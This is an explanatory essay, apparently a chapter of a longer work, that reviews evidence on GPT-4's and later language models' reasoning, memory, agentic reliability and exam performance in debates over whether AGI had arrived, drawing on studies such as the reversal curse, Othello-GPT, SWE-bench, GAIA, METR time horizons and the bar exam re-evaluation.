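Most people would need pencil and paper to multiply 347 by 682. Chain-of-thought prompting gives a model something similar, because the model can read back the sum it has written for each column.

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues gave GPT-4 worked examples of long multiplication to follow. Its accuracy improved at most sizes but still fell to zero on the largest problems. They argued that mistakes accumulate over many steps and that this might be an inherent limit of Transformers. But the argument assumes that mistakes go uncorrected. People also make mistakes in long multiplication, and they catch many of them by checking.

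Reasoning models, including o1's successors, can also check their work. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (2025), Kreitner, Hager and colleagues tested eight leading models, including GPT-5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models added almost perfectly, even without long reasoning. On multiplication and division, models that answered with little or no reasoning got, on average, at most about the first nine of 15 digits right. Models that reasoned at length did much better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, but could not check what happened inside the companies' systems.

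Answers given without written working are still unreliable, at least from small models. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models nearly 17,000 multiplications of at most three digits by four, with no room for working. The best model got 60.8 percent right. The wrong answers were often close. One model's were off by 1.1 percent on average, and when it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 93 percent of the time.

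In the early 2020s, language models scored below 10 percent on competition mathematics, even after fine-tuning. Bolton and colleagues point out that language models have since helped to settle some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-3 was weak at arithmetic, but that was a very poor indication of how far language models were from serious mathematics.

### Familiar tasks with new rules

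A model can do well on a familiar task because it has a general method or because it has seen thousands of similar cases. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tried to tell these apart by changing the rules of 11 kinds of task without changing the method needed. One task was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, you carry when a column reaches 9, so 45 + 36 is 82.

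| Base | GPT-4, answering at once | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 seems to have mostly understood the question, since it was right 90 percent of the time when Wu and colleagues asked which number comes next in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests that familiarity mattered a lot.

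Other tasks gave similar results. Working step by step, GPT-4 correctly predicted what short Python programs would do 74 percent of the time, but 25 percent of the time when the programs counted list positions from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy on logic problems fell from 99 to 83 percent when the premises contradicted common sense.

The last column of the table is the best evidence in GPT-4's favour. Sixteen examples can't cover all the two-digit sums in base 9, so a model that could only recite would not have reached 88 percent. But a person who understood the method and had enough time would make very few mistakes. Wu and colleagues sensibly conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

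Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, used a similar method to test planning. His group gave models problems from Blocksworld, a standard exercise in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, and checked the plans with a program. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. When the group replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, GPT-4's success rate fell below 5 percent, though the change would not affect an ordinary planning program because the logic is the same.

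In 2024 the group tested an early version of o1. It solved about 98 percent of the ordinary problems and 53 percent of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24 percent of larger problems, which needed plans of 20 steps or more. The new training had therefore enabled o1 to solve the test that GPT-4 failed, but its performance still depended on the wording of the problem and the length of the plan. Kambhampati proposed letting a language model suggest plans and having a separate program check them.

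### Invented facts

In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Such errors happen largely because language models are trained to give high probability to likely text, and a well-formed case name is likely text whether or not the case exists. No general pattern would let a model work out an isolated fact, such as an obscure person's birthday.

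In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a group of mostly OpenAI researchers argue that benchmarks make the problem worse. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so it always pays to guess. Suppose a wrong answer cost three points instead. A model with probability *p* of being right would then gain by answering only if

$$p - 3(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 0.75$$

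OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model answered almost every question on a test of short factual questions and got 75 percent of them wrong. A small version of the newer GPT-5 gave about as many correct answers, but it got only 26 percent of all the questions wrong because it declined to answer about half of them. This is a large improvement, but a person who answered a quarter of questions wrongly would not be a reliable source.

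### The reversal curse

Some failures involve facts that a model has learned. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". To ensure that the facts were new to the model, they invented people and gave each a description, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". They wrote 30 versions of each fact, keeping the name and description in the same order, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them and asked about the facts in both directions.

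| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question reversed the order of the fact, GPT-3 gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts in both orders did not help.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. Asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it named them 79 percent of the time. Given those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This result is less certain because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid answering questions about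 private individuals, but models without such training showed the same gap.

GPT-4 could do the logic, since it easily reverses the fact when it is in the prompt. The problem comes from how training stores facts. Text that mentions the son first trains a model to predict the mother from the son, but not the reverse. Writing out a chain of thought may not help much, because the model first has to recall the fact, and the mother's name is a poor cue for it.

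Other ways of training reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80 percent on a task where Meta's Llama got zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, with names kept intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. They thought more text alone would not be enough, because most facts are rare even on the whole internet. The reversal curse therefore counts against the strict view that developers only needed to enlarge GPT-3. It is much weaker evidence against deep learning, because training on reversed text is a small change to existing methods.

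### The octopus

Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system could not learn to understand language from text alone, however much it had. They imagined two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander.

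In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, an octopus intercepts the messages between two islanders, learns to imitate them, and then takes the place of one. It can keep up small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with a couple of sticks, it can't work out useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a connection between language and something outside it, and they conclude that a system can't learn this connection from language alone.

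The story is less convincing as a description of GPT-4, which was trained on far more text than two islanders' messages. Its training data surely included survival guides, physics textbooks and many accounts of bear attacks, and it could combine these into decent advice without any direct experience of bears. Bender and Koller could reply that giving decent advice isn't understanding. They may be right, but then their argument no longer predicts what such a system will fail to do, and most definitions of AGI are about what a system can do.

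### A game board inside a network

Experiments can settle the related question of whether a network trained only to predict the next token can build an internal model of whatever produced the tokens. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move has to trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to keep track of the colours on the board.

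Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello. Each game was a list of moves such as "E3", and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. In new games, 0.01 percent of its next-move predictions were illegal, compared with 93 percent before training. It had not memorised the games, since another copy, trained without any of the games that start with one particular opening move (a quarter of all possible games), still had an error rate of 0.02 percent.

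Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. As Othello-GPT processes a game, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. They trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7 percent of squares. A probe might learn to compute the board from traces of the moves, so they also trained one on an Othello-GPT with random parameters. That probe misclassified about 26 percent of squares, so most of the information came from what Othello-GPT had learned.

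This doesn't yet show that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to choose moves. To test that, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a different state for it, for example white instead of black. They repeated this in the later layers so that the network could not restore the original colour. Then they compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. On average there were 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, which can't have appeared in Othello-GPT's training data.

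Later work strengthened the result. Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that a very simple one is enough if it is trained to distinguish "my disc" from "the opponent's disc" rather than black from white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy.

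Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample to the claim that predicting tokens can produce only a collection of surface patterns. But Othello is a very favourable case, because the board has only 64 squares and the list of moves completely determines its state, while text leaves out most of what happens in the world. Othello-GPT also needed a huge number of games. When Li and colleagues trained it on about 112,000 championship games instead of 20 million random ones, about 5 percent of its predicted moves were illegal.

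### LeCun's world model

LeCun's doubts were about the common sense that text leaves out. He thought people learn a lot of it by watching and touching things and rarely write it down. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, he argued, because the teenager already knows how objects move. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a machine built around a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what each possible action would lead to, so that the machine can try out plans before acting.

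He wanted machines to learn this from video. Predicting every pixel is impossible because nobody can foresee exactly how each leaf on a tree will move, so he proposed that the system predict a summary that leaves out such details.

In a podcast that January, LeCun gave the test case of an object on a table, which moves with the table when you push it. He said that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Later versions of ChatGPT answered the question correctly. His prediction about what models could say was wrong, which suggests that he underestimated how much physical knowledge people put into writing without meaning to. His claim about acting in the world held up better, because moving objects is much harder than describing how they move.

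### Putting the old questions to new models

Marcus and Davis had collected many questions of this kind. In August 2020 they published a set of GPT-3's failures in MIT Technology Review. In one example, a very thirsty person has poured a glass of cranberry juice and accidentally added a teaspoon of grape juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die.

In June 2022 Scott Alexander tried some of Marcus's old questions on the latest version of GPT-3 and found that it got most of them right. He took this as a sign that the remaining mistakes would disappear in later models. Marcus replied that a few repaired examples proved little, partly because OpenAI might have trained the newer version on published failures. His objection was fair for those questions, but such training can hardly explain improvement across so many kinds of task.

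Alexander also made a bet about image generators, which at the time often mixed up who was holding or wearing what. He bet that by June 2025 one of them would get every detail right for at least three of five complicated descriptions, with ten tries at each. He claimed victory within a few months and had to retract the claim, but GPT-4o met the terms in 2025.

In his 2022 debate with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, Pinker treated the blunders as evidence about how a system works, so he thought they mattered even if later models stopped making them. A model that gets an answer right after seeing enough similar cases may still lack the ideas that a person would use. Aaronson cared more about results. He asked Pinker to imagine an AI that could do everything Einstein did, thousands of times faster, and thought it would hardly matter whether we called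 such a machine generally intelligent. Pinker answered that imagining such a machine doesn't show how to build one, or that scaling up GPT-3 would lead to it.

Most of the examples turned out as Aaronson and Alexander expected. Newer models can handle the juice example, short additions and small Blocksworld problems. Pinker was right that failures can reveal how a system works, though some revealed more than others. Models still get long multiplication wrong when they don't write out the working, because it requires too much computation in one pass, and they still invent facts because their training rewards plausible text. These weaknesses have lasted because they come from how the models work. Developers have reduced them mainly by letting models reason at greater length, giving them tools for calculation and rewarding them for saying they don't know.

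## Memory, autonomy and long tasks

GPT-4 retained nothing from one conversation to the next, so a user who had spent an hour explaining a project had to explain it again in a new conversation. It also did nothing until someone sent it a prompt. A person with either limitation would struggle to keep a job, so both matter if AGI is defined by the work it can do.

### Why the models forgot

A model's weights change during training but not during use. After training GPT-4, OpenAI ran many copies with identical weights, and nothing users typed altered them. In-context learning doesn't give a model lasting memory, because it works only on text that is still in the prompt.

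A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, including its own replies, that it can take into account at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. GPT-4 launched with windows of 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, or about 6,000 and 25,000 words. Longer windows need much more computation because a standard Transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. When a conversation outgrew the window, the chat program had to drop or summarise the oldest messages.

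### Notes and loops

Programmers soon found ways to work around both limitations. For memory, they used retrieval, in which a program keeps documents or old conversations outside the model, searches them when the user asks something, and pastes the best matches into the prompt. A simple search scores each document by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. The model learns nothing lasting from this, and retrieval doesn't help if the search picks the wrong document.

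For initiative, they used agent programs, which send a model one prompt after another. AutoGPT, which became popular in spring 2023, worked roughly like this:

1. The user typed in a goal, such as comparing five cheap laptops.
2. AutoGPT put the goal into a prompt, with a list of commands that the model could use to search the web, write files or run code.
3. GPT-4 replied with a plan and one command.
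4. AutoGPT carried out the command and added the result to the next prompt.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeated until GPT-4 declared the goal achieved or the user stopped the program.

In such a loop, one bad step can ruin everything after it. The chances of success multiply, so if each step is 95 percent reliable, 20 independent steps all succeed only 36 percent of the time.

| Reliability of each step | All of 20 steps succeed | All of 100 steps succeed |
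| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent can beat these odds if it notices and corrects its mistakes, but GPT-4 was bad at this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, examined 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them it mainly repeated actions that had already failed. This was true of only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1.

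In his March 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that if language models turned out to have disappointing economic value, the most likely reason would be that people still had to check everything they produced. He didn't expect them to disappoint, but he compared them to his Tesla, which seemed able to do everything but still needed to become much more reliable.

### Three tests from 2023

In 2023, researchers published several tests of whether models could carry out a series of actions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of four kinds of website for *WebArena*, including an online shop and a discussion forum, and wrote 812 tasks for them. One task was to plan a route around Pittsburgh's art museums and save it in a project's files. At each step, GPT-4 received the task, its own previous action and a text outline of the page with a number for every button. It reasoned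 in writing and chose an action, such as clicking on button 1582.

The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4 percent of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78 percent of a sample of 170, taking 110 seconds per task on average. The best agent's prompt gave no advice about impossible tasks. When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task was impossible, it gave up on 55 percent of the possible tasks and completed only 11.7 percent overall. GPT-4 was also inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues had written many tasks in several versions that differed only in details such as names, and GPT-4 completed every version in only four of 61 such groups.

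*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects. For each one, the model had to change the code so that it passed the project's own tests. There is no human score, but human programmers had already resolved every issue. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, far too much for any context window of the time, so the models saw only files selected by a keyword search. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the issues.

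In almost half of the cases, the search returned a selection of 27,000 tokens that contained none of the files that needed changing. But Claude 2 solved only 4.8 percent of the tasks even when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files. With files chosen by the search, its score fell from 1.96 to 1.22 percent when the selection grew from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, even though the larger selection included more of the right files and fit within the model's 100,000-token window. A larger window would therefore not have been enough. Unlike a human programmer, the models also had to write the change in one go without running the code, which made the test harder for them.

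Unlike most benchmarks, *GAIA* (2023), by Mialon, Fourrier, LeCun and colleagues, uses questions that people find easy but tedious. A typical question asks how many patients a certain clinical trial enrolled, according to a government website. Harder ones require more steps and more tools, such as a web browser and a program that reads spreadsheets. People needed about 7 minutes per question at the easiest level and 18 at the hardest.

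| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | All 466 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 94% | 92% | 87% | 92% |
| GPT-4, with tools that a person chose for each question | 30% | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14% | 0.4% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9% | 3% | 0% | 4% |

Mialon and colleagues wrote that AGI depends on a system being as robust as the average person on questions like those in their GAIA benchmark. GPT-4 was nowhere near that standard, though it did far better than most people on law and medical exams.

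### Was the software to blame?

The GAIA results give little support to the argument that these scores show only that the software of 2023 was bad, because the software around GPT-4 should supply memory and initiative. AutoGPT supplied the loop and the tools, but it raised GPT-4's overall score by less than one percentage point. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 was partly at fault, so a better program might have done more.

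Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built SWE-agent, a program that lets a model search through a project, edit files and run tests. With it, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, compared with 1.3 percent when it had to answer in one go. The early scores therefore understated what GPT-4 could do, by nearly a factor of ten in this case, though it still failed seven problems out of eight.

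Later models gained much more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports GAIA scores on 165 of the questions. GPT-4.1, a successor from April 2025, scored about 50 percent with either of two agent programs, and Claude Opus 4 had the highest listed score, 65 percent. The choice of program can matter a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37 percent with one and 64 percent with the other, though the second run also used a higher reasoning setting. The reply is partly right. Good software was necessary, but the best software anyone is known to have built for GPT-4 did not make it a reliable agent.

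Another version of the reply is that memory and autonomy aren't part of intelligence. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from ability, which makes sense because people decide how much freedom to give a system. Brain surgery in 1953 left Henry Molaison unable to form most new lasting memories, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. Few people would say he lacked general intelligence.

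This is a good argument against treating GPT-4's forgetting as proof that it was unintelligent. But Molaison needed care for the rest of his life and could not have held a job that depended on remembering last week. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous and better than people at their work, so under that definition it doesn't matter whether the missing ability counts as intelligence.

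### Measuring autonomy in human time

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed a way to measure autonomy. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model itself may take only a few seconds.

METR first times skilled people on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 2 and 8 minutes give 4. Then it runs an AI agent on the same task about eight times. Finally, it fits a curve to the results for all the tasks:

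$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, this chance is one half.

The tasks are mostly software work. In one of the shortest, the model has to pick out the shell script from four files, which takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the settings of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and greatly speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes 8 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1*, by METR (2026), uses 228 tasks, of which 66 take less than a minute, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the horizon of the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. METR's first version had put it at 5.4 minutes.

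Succeeding half the time is a low standard for work that nobody checks. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models could complete 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. For GPT-4, that would mean tasks that take a person less than a minute. If we take a factor of five, the curve relating success to task length gives GPT-4 about an 8 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour.

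*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Errors would then compound over minutes instead of steps, and the 80 percent horizon would be about a third as long as the 50 percent one. The measured gap is wider, so models fail at more short tasks and succeed at more long ones than they would under this pattern. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in how hard they are for a model.

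The exact figure for GPT-4's time horizon is unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slightly better model could therefore have had a much longer horizon. They also note that for 29 percent of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement from timed attempts.

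None of this brings GPT-4 close to autonomous work. The researcher Richard Ngo suggested describing AGI by time, with a "one-month AGI" outperforming most knowledgeable people given a month for each task. A working month is about 167 hours, nearly 2,900 times GPT-4's horizon. Even if METR's estimate were ten times too low, GPT-4 would succeed only half the time on tasks that take people about 35 minutes. METR's tasks also suit models well, since a program can mark them and they don't involve dealing with other people. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning.

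### From minutes to hours

Horizons have become far longer since then. The table combines METR's figures with two from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's earlier data.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 (a similar model in its place) | 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour |
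| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's older set of tasks. The figures for 2025 don't include a March 2026 correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The increase from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview is still more than 250-fold in about three years.

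In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January it had only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and it had measured human times for five of them. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's plot ends with Claude Mythos, so this method can't be used to tell how much further the models of late 2026 have come. The 16-hour limit is two working days, about a tenth of Ngo's month.

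### Learning that lasts

A model can have a long time horizon without lasting memory. It can work through a 16-hour task with a large context window and a file of notes, then keep no memory of it. METR's comparison with people does not show this weakness, because the people it timed had the right skills but were also new to the project.

Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of such experience. They gave outside contractors some real problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A contractor who stays for a year gains some of the maintainers' experience, but a model with fixed weights carries nothing from one job to the next except its notes.

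Astra did fairly well on the ARC-AGI-3 games with only notes to carry forward. Notes are less suitable for skills that are hard to put into words, and because the file keeps growing, someone or something has to decide which notes the model should read.

The alternative is continual learning, in which a system keeps changing its weights while people use it. One obstacle is that training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Another is that a company serves millions of users with the same weights, so it would have to keep a separate set for each user or let one user's mistakes affect everyone. Some systems, such as the best ARC entry of 2024, train further during a test, but only to solve the puzzles in that test. Companies can also train a new model on records of an old one's work, though this is slow and the model in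 use doesn't improve in the meantime.

No leading model of 2026 seems to learn lastingly from its experience in ordinary use. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that a system that cannot adapt quickly from little data could never do research, because a researcher's work changes constantly. This claim is too strong, because a model can adapt within its context window, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved an open mathematical problem without relying on memory of previous jobs. The argument is stronger for work such as running a laboratory, where people rely on what they have learned over years about which instruments drift, which colleagues to ask and which ideas have failed.

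## GPT-4 and the claim that AGI had arrived

GPT-4 kept no memory of its users between conversations and failed at most tasks that took several steps. Yet within a year of its release in March 2023, researchers at Microsoft had reported "sparks" of AGI in it, two well-known computer scientists had written that AGI was already here, and Elon Musk had asked a court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI. They were mostly impressed by how much it could do in a single conversation, and the exam results OpenAI reported for it were the easiest evidence to quote.

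### School and professional exams

OpenAI gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 more than 30 tests written for people, and estimated the percentage of human test-takers that each model had beaten.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform Bar Exam, for new lawyers | 10th percentile | 90th |
| LSAT, for law school applicants | 40th | 88th |
| GRE Verbal, for graduate school applicants | 63rd | 99th |
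| GRE Writing | 54th | 54th |
| Biology olympiad, US semifinal | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
| AP Calculus BC, a course for strong school students | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces, programming contests | Below 5th | Below 5th |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |

GPT-4 did at least as well as a typical candidate on most of the tests, but its worst results were surprisingly poor. The AMC 10 has 25 questions with five options each and gives 6 points for a right answer, so someone who guessed every time would score 30 on average, which is what GPT-4 scored. An empty answer sheet would have scored 37.5, because the contest gives 1.5 points for each blank. GPT-4 also reached the 99th percentile in a biology olympiad, and a person who could do that would almost certainly beat an empty sheet on the AMC 10. High exam scores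 are therefore weaker evidence of GPT-4's other abilities than they would be of a person's.

The results fit the views of people who believed in scaling. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, so its exam skills seem to have come from learning to predict text. OpenAI had accurately forecast GPT-4's loss on unseen code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also forecast the success rate on most of a set of short Python problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest ones. But OpenAI published no advance forecasts for the exams.

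### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

OpenAI says that it did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams but that a minority of the questions were in the training data. To find them, it removed spaces and symbols from each question, picked three stretches of 50 characters at random, and searched the training data for an exact copy of any of them. It then scored GPT-4 with and without the flagged questions and reported the lower score. The search flagged 39 percent of the LSAT questions, but GPT-4 did slightly better on the rest, so copied questions probably don't explain its LSAT score.

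An exact search misses reworded questions and web pages that explain an answer without repeating the question. Soon after GPT-4's release, the engineer Horace He gave the model ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and ten recent ones. It solved all the old problems and none of the recent ones. Its training data mostly ends in September 2021, so it could have seen solutions only to the old problems. Twenty problems is a small sample, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

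The search found no copied bar exam questions, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out that nobody outside OpenAI can verify this.

### The 90th percentile

GPT-4's bar exam result became its most famous score, and was probably too high. The exam is worth 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for the essays. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not say where its percentile came from.

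Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the 90th-percentile figure to a likely source. The researchers who ran the test for OpenAI had mentioned in a footnote a percentile chart from a recent exam, and an Illinois chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were retaking it. The median candidate scores about 264 in February, compared with about 282 in July.

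Martínez compared GPT-4 with other groups.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People taking the exam in July | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| Everyone taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

For the last two rows, he assumed that scores follow a bell curve and estimated its average and spread from official data. If *F*(*s*) is the share of first-timers who score below *s*, and *c* is the pass mark, the share of successful first-timers whom GPT-4 beat is

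$$\frac{F(298) - F(c)}{1 - F(c)}$$

*F*(298) is 0.62. If 30 percent of first-timers fail, for example, the result is 0.32/0.70, or 46 percent.

These estimates assume that GPT-4's reported score is correct. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the essay score, because the graders had not used the standard marking scheme. He also noted that people take the exam from memory, whereas GPT-4 had been trained on so much legal text that it was more like a candidate taking an open-book exam. The researchers who reported the original score reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

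Even his lowest overall estimate puts GPT-4 close to the middle of a group of qualified lawyers, which few people would have expected from a computer program in 2020. But writing essays is closer to a lawyer's work than answering multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4's essays beat only 15 percent of that group's. His estimate is also more consistent than the 90th percentile with GPT-4's poor marks for writing elsewhere.

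### Sparks of AGI

Later in March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had used a text-only version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. Because they did not know what was in its training data, they distrusted standard benchmarks and made up tasks that were unlikely to be on the web.

In one task, Bubeck and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. The model had not been trained on pictures, but it had to give coordinates for every part of the animal. The result was crude but recognisable. The researchers then removed the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to add it back, which it did, placing the horn on the head. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they would not fall. GPT-4 suggested laying the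 eggs on the book in three rows of three, so that together they could support the laptop.

They also ran some conventional tests. On 100 programming problems published after GPT-4's main training, it solved 38 percent at the first attempt, about the same as human users of the site the problems came from. This is good evidence that memorised answers don't explain all of GPT-4's skill at programming, regardless of what explains its results on the Codeforces problems.

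Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, which lists the abilities to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, learn quickly and learn from experience.

Bubeck and colleagues also reported GPT-4's weaknesses. Asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, it answered 88, then worked through the steps, got the correct answer of 92 and called the first answer a typo. On 100 such problems with single-digit numbers, it was right only 58 percent of the time. When it had to write out the steps first, it got every problem right with numbers up to 40. The researchers thought GPT-4 struggled to plan ahead because it produces its answer one token at a time. They also noted that it lacked long-term memory and could not keep learning.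 Planning and learning from experience are part of the psychologists' definition of intelligence, so "incomplete" is an important qualification in the researchers' conclusion.

Outsiders objected that they could not check the results. OpenAI had trained the public version further, partly for safety, and Bubeck later said this had made its unicorn drawings worse. If the public model failed on the same prompts, that would not prove that the early one had. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal. They had also chosen which conversations to print, and their employer had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that the paper was a public relations pitch in the format of research.

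The objection is fair, and it means that the paper's examples don't show how often GPT-4 succeeded. They are better evidence of what it could do at all. Even one drawing of a unicorn with its horn in the right place would count against the claim that a text predictor could never put it there.

### Turing tests

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000, a machine would be able to fool an average person at least 30 percent of the time after five minutes.

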